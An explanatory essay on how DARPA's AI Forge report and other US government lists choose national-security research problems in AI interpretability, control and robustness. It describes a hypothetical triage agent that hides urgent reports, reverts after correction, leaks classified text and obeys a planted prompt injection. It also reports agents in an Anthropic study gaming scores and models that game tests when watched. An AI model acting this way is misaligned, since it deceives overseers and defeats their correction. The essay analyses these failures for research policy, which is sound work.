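# Critical AI challenges for national security: how government reports choose research problems in AI reliability and control

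## Who writes these reports and what they are for

Reports on AI research priorities for national security list problems that a government or its expert advisers want researchers to solve before armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on AI. A typical entry, or research challenge, includes a weakness of current systems, a question for researchers and a goal. In the United States, at least five kinds of body write such lists, and they differ most in what they can do after publishing them. Many can only advise, but the president can direct agencies, and a funding agency can invite researchers to apply for money.

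### Panels and commissions that advise

JASON is a group of independent scientists who study technical questions under contract for federal agencies. Its clients have included the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and many of its studies are classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. JASON wrote a study of AI research for the Pentagon in 2017. Two years later the Pentagon moved to end the contract, which other agencies also used to order JASON's work. Congress then directed the department to make a new arrangement, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. JASON still produces studies, including *Plutonium Aging* (2026), which Congress ordered, on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons last. Because JASON depends on others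 to request and fund its work, it has little room to put a neglected problem on the agenda itself.

The Defense Science Board was the Pentagon's standing committee of outside experts. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to merge with a sister committee, the Defense Innovation Board, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, announced the merger. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gives the new board's mission as "independent advice and recommendations" and announces a three-day closed session in May, at which members would study classified material, deliberate and vote on findings.

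A 1972 law normally requires such committees to meet in public, announce themselves in the government's official gazette and keep records, though they may close classified discussions. Disputes over whether the law covers a panel can go to court. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued over Project Meridian, a panel led by Elon Musk and two others that is mapping the weapons and technologies the military will need. The groups want a judge to halt the panel's work until it complies with the law, El Cronista reported in *Weapons wish list* (2026).

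Advice from these boards can become policy and later lose prominence. The Defense Innovation Board proposed principles for the ethical use of AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that appoints a new committee of volunteers for each study. The members must agree on a text and take it through outside review, which makes the reports careful but slow to produce. In 2023, one committee published a report on how to test systems that contain AI. The Air Force had requested it but, like any sponsor, was free to ignore it.

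Congress can also set up a temporary commission by law, as it did in 2018 for AI and national security. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence and that those limits are hard to know in advance. It judged the testing methods for older equipment insufficient. It asked for more federal research money for security and robustness, and for work that helps users understand whether a system is operating as intended. It also wanted the government's standards institute to supply, and regularly update, the measures agencies use to judge AI. The commission had no authority over any agency, but its audience included the legislators who created it, who write the budget and can turn a recommendation into law.

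### White House plans and funding agencies

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is more closely tied to government action. It is formally a set of policy suggestions, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described it, but the agencies it addresses answer to the president, and some of them have acted. In response to one recommendation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, renamed a consortium of about 280 members and changed its scope. Another recommendation was that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. That programme now exists as AI Forge.

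A president can use an executive order to require executive branch officials to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. An order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up American science with AI. The Department of Energy published a list of 26 challenges for the mission in February 2026, as Nuclear News reported in *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

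A funding agency can use its own roadmap to tell researchers directly what to apply for. DARPA's *AI Forge* report, whose full title is *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, is one such roadmap. DARPA presents it as the primary guide for university teams preparing proposals and pitches for the programme. Professors don't have to change their research because of a JASON study, but those who want AI Forge money have to show that their projects address one of the listed challenges.

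### The three sponsors

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a Pentagon agency that pays outside teams for risky research with a possible military use. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a civilian agency with the broader purpose of advancing science, and it funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators, according to its *Super Intelligence*. NSF and DARPA developed AI Forge together, working closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre at NIST.

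CAISI mainly tests AI models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them before the models were released, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff could see what the models could do. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, also reported that new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified settings.

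The centre has had three names in under three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST announced its conversion into CAISI. NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which confirms the initials on the AI Forge forum's site. The likely reason is an order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same things as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the new name does not mean the subject has changed. Agencies need not correct older documents, so the AI Forge report of June 2026 and DARPA's page on the programme still use CAISI.

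The centre's condition matters because AI Forge relies on it for guidance. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

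### The AI Forge report in brief

*Critical AI Challenges for National Security* appeared on 1 June 2026. DARPA and NSF sponsored it, with guidance from CAISI, and drew partly on a workshop with companies and agencies that January. Its main readers are university researchers, though DARPA also hopes to persuade frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, to invest in the same problems later. It contains 15 research challenges in three categories, called thrusts, of five each. AI interpretability covers ways to make a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. AI control covers techniques for building systems that reliably do what people intend, and adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. Each challenge consists of a driving question and a page or less of background. A forum of universities,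 companies and government bodies, administered by a nonprofit, is to choose and fund the projects. DARPA planned to update the list every six months. The first revision, Cycle 2, has four thrusts and nine challenges, according to the forum's site, which GovSignals hosts.

### An agent that sorts reports

The 15 challenges assume some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from an example. In this invented one, an analyst who follows a border region receives 1,000 reports a week, including diplomatic cables, intercepted messages and translated news. An AI system reads them first and sorts them into an urgent tray and a routine tray. There is real interest in such tools. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a group in NIST's consortium is to work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on flawed reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and other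 weaknesses of language models, so that intelligence analysts can use the models.

The sorting system is built on a foundation model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data and that customers can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting contracts for a law firm. To adapt it for sorting, engineers write instructions, perhaps train it further on old reports, and connect it to tools such as a search engine for the archive and a file for its own notes. The result is an agent, a system that uses tools and memory to pursue a task over many steps. If a report is doubtful, the agent may look up the source's record, find a second report about the same convoy, and add a line to its notes before choosing a tray.

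Those extra steps make mistakes harder to trace. A wrong note on Monday can send a report to the wrong tray on Friday, when no one is looking at Monday's work anymore. DARPA describes a shift from asking why a model produced a particular text to asking why a system took a whole sequence of actions.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For the sorting agent, it could be 1,000 old reports that experienced analysts have already sorted, with 20 marked urgent. An agent that puts everything in the routine tray would agree with the analysts on 980 reports and score 98 per cent, but it would be useless because it would miss every urgent one. A better rule would count missed urgent reports separately, but the test would still consist of last year's reports, and conditions at the border may have changed. DARPA complains that results from today's static benchmarks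 do not credibly predict performance in real use, and that capable agents can game a test once they learn they are being tested.

People investigating a model's mistake may have white-box or black-box access. With white-box access, they can examine the numerical weights that training produced and the activity that a given report sets off inside the model. With black-box access, they can see only what goes in and what comes out. An agency that rents a model over a company's interface often has only black-box access. It can still learn a good deal, for instance by changing the name of the source in a report, running it again and checking whether the report moves to the other tray. That experiment can show that the name mattered, but not which mechanism in the model made it matter. The AI Forge list has a challenge for each kind of access.

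The analyst's two trays also make it easier to tell reliability, control and security apart. For example, a clearly urgent report of troops massing at night might land in the routine tray.

The model may have misread the report because it was in a dialect that was rare in the training data. Nobody interfered and the agent stayed within its task, so this is a failure of reliability, which means doing the job correctly and consistently, including on unusual inputs. More varied training data might help, as might designing the agent to notice when it is uncertain and ask the analyst.

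The agent may instead have understood the report. It was told to keep the urgent tray short, and it has learned to do so by holding back anything that would lengthen the list. When the analyst corrects it, it returns to the habit within a day. This is a control problem, which means the operators cannot make the system pursue what they intended, or cannot make a correction last. It is also a control problem when an agent copies a secret passage into a summary for readers without clearance because the passage seemed necessary.

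In a third version, a foreign service knew that an AI system read the reports first. It planted a text with a hidden instruction to treat all news of troop movements as routine, and the agent followed it. This is a security failure. Unlike a fix for the dialect problem, which lasts until the language changes, a defence against planted instructions has to withstand people who are paid to study it and try new attacks.

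Whatever the cause, the analyst sees a report in the wrong tray. In practice the causes also mix, since an agent that misreads unusual text is easier to fool with it. The AI Forge thrusts do not follow these divisions exactly either. DARPA gave the control thrust the subtitle "Ensuring Reliable Performance", and the first challenge in it is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to seek human guidance when the stakes are high. The misread dialect would therefore count as a control problem on DARPA's list, although it is plainly a failure of reliability.

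## What makes a research problem critical

In the border example, a report in the wrong tray could lead to deaths, whichever failure put it there. But the companies that build the models might fix the fault for reasons of their own, so the danger alone doesn't settle who should pay to prevent it. DARPA's case for AI Forge is that companies won't do enough on many such problems. Under this market-gap argument, government must fund certain problems because companies lack the incentive to.

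### The argument, step by step

DARPA describes a gap between the AI that companies develop and the AI that military missions demand. Its argument has five steps:

1. National security makes demands on AI that ordinary use does not.
2. Meeting those demands brings no immediate commercial payoff.
3. Companies therefore invest too little in the necessary research.
4. University teams can make progress if they get frontier models and large amounts of computing power.
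5. Companies will then take up the results.

DARPA's case against relying on companies takes up one paragraph and includes no figures. Matthew Marge, the manager of AI Forge, was blunter in August, when he told a conference of dialogue researchers that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*). DARPA is more careful about whether companies will take up the results, and calls its view a hypothesis.

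### Are the demands special?

DARPA names five demands on AI systems: they must work where mistakes can kill, act faster than people can supervise, respect the privacy boundaries of people and organisations, connect securely to old infrastructure, and pass strict certification. Some civilian buyers make each of these demands too. Hospitals have lives at stake, trading firms let software act in milliseconds, and many banks still depend on programs that are decades old. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that drugs, cars and aircraft already go through independent testing. A company that learned how to certify an AI system could sell it to both civilian and military buyers, such as airlines and air forces.

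Later in its report, DARPA describes ways in which the military's position is more unusual. Its data may be secret, an enemy may jam or enter its networks, and a hostile state may study its AI systems to break them. Banks have skilled enemies too, but an army can face all of these problems at once and can't suspend operations while engineers investigate. The military's demands therefore do differ in degree and in combination, but DARPA needs a stronger claim than this, because a company with civilian customers still has a reason to do the first part of the work.

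One of the 15 challenges, how to judge AI systems for scientific discovery once they surpass human experts, hardly fits the argument. Its examples include chemistry, biology and materials science, and any drug company would want an answer. The problem nevertheless kept a place in Cycle 2, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

### What companies already work on

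*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (Kraprayoon, 2025), describes the market's failures more exactly. Companies fix what costs them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a car that crashes. They have less reason to pay for basic research on the unexpected abilities of large models, because it is expensive and earns little in the short term. Protecting AI infrastructure from a foreign state takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate without a clear sign of demand. When something goes wrong among many interacting agents, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much incentive to prevent it.

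Published research supports this selective account better than a general claim of neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest categories were training models with human feedback (39 per cent), interpretability of models' internal workings (24 per cent) and robustness (13 per cent). Companies were therefore publishing on two of AI Forge's three thrusts well before the programme existed. But none of the papers addressed safety among interacting agents or limiting the harm from a model inclined to act against its developer's intentions.

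Delaney and colleagues also tried to predict which research gaps would last. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to use it. They saw no such incentive for research on multi-agent safety, on systems that are safe by design, or on deliberately building misbehaving models to test safety techniques on.

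Strauss and colleagues counted papers on safety and reliability published up to March 2025, and found 383 from five companies and 795 from six universities. Safety made up a somewhat larger share of generative AI research at the companies than at the universities. But the companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-stakes uses in areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. The universities' share was 6 per cent, so moving the work to universities would not by itself fill the gap in research on these uses.

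Counts of papers are a poor guide to spending, and none of the studies cited here includes a budget. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* used a language model to classify 378 publications from three companies by title. It found that the safety share fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, with wide margins of error. Readers pointed out that the count had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. One also objected that companies seldom publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so an outsider can't calculate what share of all their research is safety.

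A study from Anthropic in August 2026 is better evidence of what a company can now do, at least on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the research themselves. They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The agents shared their results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

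On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never worked on. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, paid $150 an hour, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use and overtook the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

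In a second experiment, closer to a company's everyday work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it arrived at a set of about 2,400 examples. Training on them brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

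At $4 an hour each, five agents use less than $1,000 of model time in 48 hours, excluding the cost of processors. It is hard to argue that companies will neglect failures they can work on so cheaply. But the agents need a test to improve against. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they warn that failures which appear only over days of agent work may take many long runs to study. DARPA has a challenge on this kind of failure, in which an agent goes wrong only after a long series of interactions. For such problems, researchers may lack ways to measure the failure more than ideas for fixing it.

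### What company work leaves out

A defender of AI Forge can reply that none of this addresses the conditions that make defence difficult. The ten failures in Anthropic's study don't involve classified data. The agents trained their models in an orderly computing environment, where no enemy was cutting connections or altering messages. A better benchmark score is also not enough to certify a system, because the official who has to approve it needs evidence about that system in a particular mission. Chen and colleagues checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

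Others have made parts of this case. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), advice to the White House from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists access to classified material as one thing federal research can bring to AI evaluation. The nonprofit MITRE (2025), which runs research centres for the federal government, proposed "Federal Frontier Labs", where vetted researchers could work with government data on secure computers, some of which would be cleared for classified work.

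The reply is right about the company studies, but AI Forge has much the same limits. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, its projects must meet the government's requirements for fundamental research, a category meant for open publication. They should also release their results under permissive open-source licences. A university team can therefore develop a method using invented secrets, but someone with a security clearance will have to test whether it works on real ones. Marge's diagram of the programme lists "operationally-relevant data" among its inputs, which could make the invented secrets more realistic. Certification is easier to study in the open because much of the difficulty is deciding what evidence would be enough.

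### Can universities do it, and will companies use it?

In his argument for universities, Marge says that companies have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. He told DARPA's news service in June that risky research requiring both breadth and computing power is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone".

Anthropic's study gives this some unexpected support. The agents trained small open models on one processor at a time, which a university could afford. The scarce resource was access to a frontier model to run the agents, which AI Forge plans to supply. The study gives less support to the value of researchers' ideas, which universities would also contribute. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from, in 30 runs, the results were about the same as in 30 runs where the agents chose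 their own direction. That finding applies to failures with good benchmarks, and human judgement may matter more where someone first has to work out what to measure.

Access could also be a problem. In the first cycle, teams use models and computing power through the cloud, and a project's budget could not exceed $1.5 million. Credits for a company's hosted model usually give only black-box access, so a team that wants to study internal mechanisms would need an open model. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were especially well suited to this kind of interpretability research because it doesn't require the largest models. Research on how systems fail in use faces a worse obstacle, according to Strauss and colleagues, because outsiders can rarely see companies' records of user interactions and safety incidents.

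One difficulty with the argument is that if solving a problem brings no payoff, it isn't obvious why a company would use the solution. DARPA's answer is that public money can "de-risk" the research by paying for the uncertain early stage, after which companies can see a viable path to investing. That works when customers already want the result and only the cost or risk of the research puts companies off. Kraprayoon thinks such customers exist, since companies need better security to sell to large firms and regulated industries. It doesn't work when the armed forces are the only customer, because adoption then depends on whether the Pentagon makes the feature a condition of its contracts, which no university project can arrange.

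### Three problems put through the argument

The planted text in the border example told the agent to treat troop movements as routine. Engineers call this prompt injection, and businesses have the same problem. If a company's agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward customer records, the company may lose money and customers, and perhaps a lawsuit. Prompt injection was one of the ten failures in Anthropic's study, so the claim that companies have no incentive to work on it is wrong. Government does face a more determined opponent. DARPA wants defences against an attacker that keeps probing the system, possibly with thousands of automated attempts a second, and changes tactics as it learns. A good score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a system can withstand such an attacker. But large companies also face automated attackers, so the difference between what government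 and companies need looks small.

A better candidate is an agent that works across classification levels, like the one that copied a secret passage into a summary for uncleared readers. It must leave out both the passage and any conclusion that would reveal it. DARPA wants a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can do and where information can go, with strong evidence that the limits hold. Checking every action beforehand would slow the agent too much, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions might wait for approval, while others would be checked afterward.

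Law firms must keep clients' files apart and hospitals must protect patients' records, so companies can earn money from the basic mechanism. They have less reason to work on the government's own clearance rules or the proof its security officials will demand. University research is also limited here, because an open project can't test its sandbox on real classified traffic. Adoption should still be straightforward if agencies refuse to buy agents without this protection.

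The argument is strongest for a model that keeps learning in the field while an enemy feeds it data. For example, a system could identify vehicles from the air and adjust itself each day to what it sees. An enemy could then park decoys that look slightly more like civilian trucks every week. No single picture would look alarming, but after two months the system would ignore a missile launcher. DARPA wants methods that can distinguish such manipulation from a real change in conditions, remove what the model wrongly learned without retraining all of it, and stop gradual damage from building up.

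Businesses face this problem too, since spam filters learn from mail that spammers write. But a company can often return to last month's model or wait for careful retraining, which DARPA considers too slow for a contested battlefield. Companies therefore have less incentive to solve the problem, and a university team could do useful work on it with small models and simulated adversaries. It is doubtful whether the military should want such a system yet. DARPA asserts, with little argument, that the benefits of learning in the field outweigh the risks. A commander could instead keep the model fixed and accept that it will become outdated. None of the nine titles in Cycle 2 mentions continual learning, although the two robustness challenges are broad enough to include it.

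### Other tests for a priority

In June 2025, CNAS asked the White House to prioritise research that informs policy, helps carry it out, lacks "commercial incentives for prioritization or publication", or supports the foundations of AI. DARPA's argument doesn't consider incentives to publish. A company may solve a problem and keep the solution to itself, perhaps because publishing would help competitors or attackers, and then government agencies and universities can't check the work or build on it. Public funding might still be worthwhile in such cases, although paying for disclosure could be cheaper than repeating the work. CNAS also favours research that assumes rapid progress in AI, reasoning that this research will matter most if the progress happens.

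MITRE defines a "grand challenge" as a strategically important problem in which private investment is unlikely to advance American leadership. It adds that solutions should be beyond what any single organisation can do. Yet its list of seven areas includes semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, where private companies invest heavily. Either MITRE has particular gaps within those industries in mind or it chose the areas mainly for their strategic importance. The list does not include AI assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system can be trusted. MITRE treats assurance as an "enabler" that all seven areas need, which may describe much of the AI Forge list better than "unique to national security" does.

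Kraprayoon's proposal is the closest to AI Forge in form. A year before AI Forge appeared, Kraprayoon proposed a consortium of government, companies and universities led jointly by DARPA and NSF. The priorities differ, though. One of Kraprayoon's three is the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, including protection against the theft of a model's weights, while none of the 15 challenges in Cycle 1 is about hardware. Kraprayoon also wanted an annual survey of progress to identify the most pressing problems, so that officials would check whether a problem is neglected rather than assume it.

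All these lists mix up four properties that a committee should separate before it scores or ranks problems. A problem is important if failure would do great harm, and urgent if waiting would make the harm much worse or the solution much harder. It is neglected if good work on it won't happen without extra money. It is unique to defence if civilian users don't have it.

Prompt injection is important and urgent because agents that read untrusted text are already in use, but companies are working on it and it also harms civilians. Company papers up to 2024 appeared to badly neglect safety among interacting agents, but this problem could affect markets and power grids as much as armies. Learning in the field may be important but not urgent if commanders can keep their models fixed for a few more years. A tool that fits AI-written messages into the format of one ageing military radio could be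 neglected and unique to defence but unimportant.

DARPA moves from "unique" to "neglected" as though one followed from the other. For a funder with a limited budget, it is more useful to know that a problem is neglected, because money spent on work companies would have done anyway achieves little. Delaney and colleagues wrote their survey partly to help funders avoid that duplication. Neglect is also the property most likely to change between editions of a list. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted models in the two and a half years to July 2024. By August 2026, Chen and colleagues were proposing to have automated researchers work on the problem.

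## How the problems are chosen and ranked

According to DARPA, White House officials named three areas of research, companies and agencies met six months later to look for problems in those areas, and the sponsors of AI Forge wrote up 15 of them. If the sponsors also scored the candidates for importance, urgency and neglect to decide which to fund, they haven't published the results.

### Three areas, named in advance

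The White House's science office coordinated *America's AI Action Plan*, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan recommends a technology development programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF as partners (p. 9). The recommendation is a single sentence, so DARPA had to work out what each area should contain. It talked to the people who wrote the plan while preparing the list of problems.

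One reason in the plan, quoted by Breaking Defense, is that engineers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to use where lives are at stake. This is a good argument for interpretability research but a weaker one for adversarial robustness, and it gives no reason to leave out the security of AI hardware, one of Kraprayoon's three priorities. The same group of recommendations includes one for the Pentagon to organise "AI Hackathons" for outside experts. Such events could produce a list of problems that starts from failures testers had found, but DARPA does not mention any hackathons among its sources.

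Categories fixed this early can change a topic even when they don't exclude it. When the plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the DARPA programme in a collection of IAPS staff reactions. He hoped it would also cover subjects such as interactions among AI agents, especially where industry neglects them. Agent interactions did get a challenge, but it had to fit under one of the three headings. DARPA put it under adversarial robustness and asked how a group of agents can keep working after an enemy has subverted some of them.

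Agents can also mislead each other by accident. In the border example, two agents might each take the other's guess as confirmation, so the analyst sees two apparently independent reports of a convoy that nobody observed. The first list has no separate challenge for this kind of error, which can happen without an enemy.

The evaluation of AI for scientific discovery also fit awkwardly. DARPA filed it under interpretability, although the main question is whether the results are correct. According to GovSignals, Cycle 2 puts the topic in a new fourth thrust, AI assurance. The plan's three areas therefore shaped the first list, but DARPA did not limit the second list to them.

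### The January workshop

The workshop took place in January 2026. According to Marge, it brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials, including some from NSF and NIST. A chief AI officer oversees an agency's use of AI and should know where the agency wants to use it and what stands in the way. The companies know more about how the models work and fail.

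DARPA has described the workshop's role in producing the list of challenges in several ways. The AI Forge report calls the workshop one of "multiple key sources". But DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, says the challenges "were defined during a workshop". Marge wrote in a letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, that the report was "developed in collaboration with" the companies and chief AI officers.

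These accounts are compatible if read loosely, but they imply different things about who chose the 15 problems. The participants may have defined the problems themselves, or the sponsors may have combined the workshop's results with other material over the next five months. In the second case, the participants may have agreed to something rougher than the published text. DARPA doesn't say whether the participants approved the final wording.

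The request for information shows more clearly that the areas were chosen before the problems, since the participants met "to surface challenges in these strategic thrust areas". A participant who thought the theft of a model's weights was the most serious problem would have had to argue for it under a heading chosen with other problems in mind.

DARPA lists no universities among the attendees, although university teams are to do the research. A university researcher might have pointed out that a proposed problem was nearly solved, or that nobody could make progress on it in a one-year project. DARPA also doesn't mention independent testing organisations, civil liberties groups, the contractors that build AI into military equipment, or the people who would use the systems, such as analysts. Some users may have attended as "other government stakeholders", and a chief AI officer can speak for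 users to some extent.

The eight companies are also hard to identify. DARPA does not name them in its report. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors and more than 100 universities on its page about the forum, but no companies. An outsider therefore can't check whether the eight had different kinds of customers, or whether any of them publishes its models' weights.

DARPA consulted universities in June, after the list had appeared. It gave them three weeks to describe their expertise and rank the three thrusts by their own interest, with one reply per university, and received nearly 130 replies. DARPA's programme page says this response "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. That claim is too strong, since universities have an obvious reason to answer a funder that is about to offer money. The page doesn't include the rankings, which could help DARPA predict how many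 good proposals each thrust will attract but would not show which thrust matters most.

### Five challenges for each thrust

The 15 challenges divide evenly among the three thrusts, with five in each. If each problem were equally likely to fall into any of the three, an even split would occur by chance about one time in 19, so it could be luck. More likely somebody aimed for five in each, perhaps to treat the three areas equally or to produce a tidy document. Such a quota can exclude the sixth-best problem in one thrust in favor of a less important fifth-best problem in another. Cycle 2 has no such pattern, with two, three, two and two challenges in its four thrusts.

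DARPA numbers the challenges within each thrust from 1 to 5, but the numbers are not ranks. The control challenges follow the stages of a system's life: building a model that people can steer, tracking its components, containing it, correcting it during use, and testing whether it is ready for a mission. The robustness challenges start with compromised training data and end with common measures of security.

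This arrangement makes it easier to see whether a stage is missing, but it is less helpful to a funder who can pay for work on only one of two stages. DARPA publishes no scores, ranking, or record of disagreements or rejected problems. A professor who could work equally well on tracking components or containing agents can't tell from the list which the agencies need more.

Secrecy might explain some of this. The published list is unclassified, so foreign intelligence services could use a ranking by severity to learn which weaknesses worry American agencies most. But DARPA could say how many problems the participants considered, or whether they voted, without revealing much.

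### Companies as advisers and adopters

The companies at the workshop helped choose the problems, and DARPA hopes they will adopt the solutions. Marge's diagram of the programme labels the companies as the Scientific Advisory Board, while agency representatives form a separate National Security Advisory Board. Company representatives who join the forum may read what universities told DARPA about their expertise and facilities.

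There are good reasons to involve companies. A company knows about unpublished failures in its products and the fixes it has tried. It can also tell the government which research it plans to do anyway. A funder who relies on published papers, as Delaney and colleagues had to, will miss unpublished work. A company that helped to frame a problem may also pay more attention when a university team solves it.

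But the same company benefits if the government pays for research that the company would otherwise have to fund. It therefore has a reason to describe a problem as neglected, and the market-gap argument depends on such claims. Companies may also be reluctant to describe serious weaknesses in front of seven competitors and their largest potential customers.

Testing creates a further conflict of interest. DARPA tells companies that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. This could mean influencing the tests that later determine whether an agency may buy their models. Even a company acting in good faith might prefer a test on which its own model does well.

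The first list includes two challenges that could produce evidence embarrassing to a developer, so it doesn't look like the work of companies protecting themselves. One is to find how outsiders can trace a failure to its cause without access to the model's internals, so that operators can assign accountability. The other is to develop security benchmarks credible enough to support certification. But nobody outside has seen the rejected problems, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies argued against any that they disliked more.

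### How a National Academies committee differs

Outside review is one of several safeguards for National Academies reports. A study begins with a statement of task, which sets out what the sponsor wants to know. The Academies then publish the names and short biographies of the people they propose to appoint, and invite comments on them. Federal law forbids the Academies to appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless they find the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. The Academies also publish the reviewers' names with the finished report.

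A recent example is the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a study of unsolved problems in cybersecurity. Its appendices include the statement of task, a list of the briefings the committee heard and the members' biographies, according to the contents list on the bookseller Bookswagon's page for the book. The chair was John Manferdelli, a mathematician and cryptographer who had held security posts at Microsoft, Intel and Google, according to SoS-VO's *Confronting Core Problems in Cybersecurity*. The procedure clearly allows people with industry experience to sit on a committee, but it lets readers find out who they are and judge whether a recommendation would help a former employer.

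A statement of task limits a committee much as the Action Plan limited the workshop. If the Air Force asks how to test systems that contain AI, the committee can't write about stolen model weights instead. Readers can look up the instruction in both cases, since DARPA quotes its own in a footnote. The larger difference is that a committee must then defend its draft to reviewers who did not write it, while DARPA describes no comparable step for the 15 challenges.

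DARPA's process is faster, however. The sponsors published their list five months after the workshop, whereas a committee that had started in January 2026 might still be discussing its draft when Cycle 2 appeared. A careful report on AI agents is less useful if the agents have changed by the time it comes out.

Publishing participants' names does not have to slow a meeting down. The National Academies also run a Forum on Cyber Resilience, where people from companies, universities and government discuss problems without writing a consensus report. The forum organised a meeting on the security of AI systems to "frame research priorities", in the National Academies' words, a purpose close to that of DARPA's workshop. For a forum meeting in April 2026, the National Academies (2026) published an agenda naming panellists from Google, Cornell and Pennsylvania State University, among others. One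 session covered how to contain agents and control their access to other systems. DARPA could publish a similar list for its next workshop, unless agencies have security reasons to withhold particular names.

### Thirty years of hard problems

*Cyber Hard Problems* follows two earlier lists of hard problems from the InfoSec Research Council, a group concerned with information security research. The council drew up the first in 1995 and published its successor in 2005. The 1995 document is now difficult to find, so the National Academies refer readers to an appendix of the 2005 list, which contains the original problems and reviews what had happened to them.

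According to the publisher's description of *Cyber Hard Problems*, the 2025 committee defined a cyber hard problem as an unsolved technical or research problem on which progress would significantly improve security in practice. This definition requires that a problem be important, but not that companies neglect it or that researchers could solve it soon. The committee chose ten areas, which it hoped would guide investment by agencies and companies. They range from supply chains to AI governance, according to an analyst's summary, *New Cyber Hard Problems Report Is a Blueprint* (Montenegro, 2025).

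Repeating such a list lets later authors check what became of the earlier problems. *Building a Resilient Digital Future* (2025), the National Academies' announcement of the report, credits the field with progress since 1995 and 2005 on the security of communication channels, identity management and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. Other problems remain, and new conditions such as cloud computing and global supply chains have made some of the work harder. This doesn't prove that the lists caused the progress, since companies needed secure connections to sell things online and would have worked on them without a council's advice.

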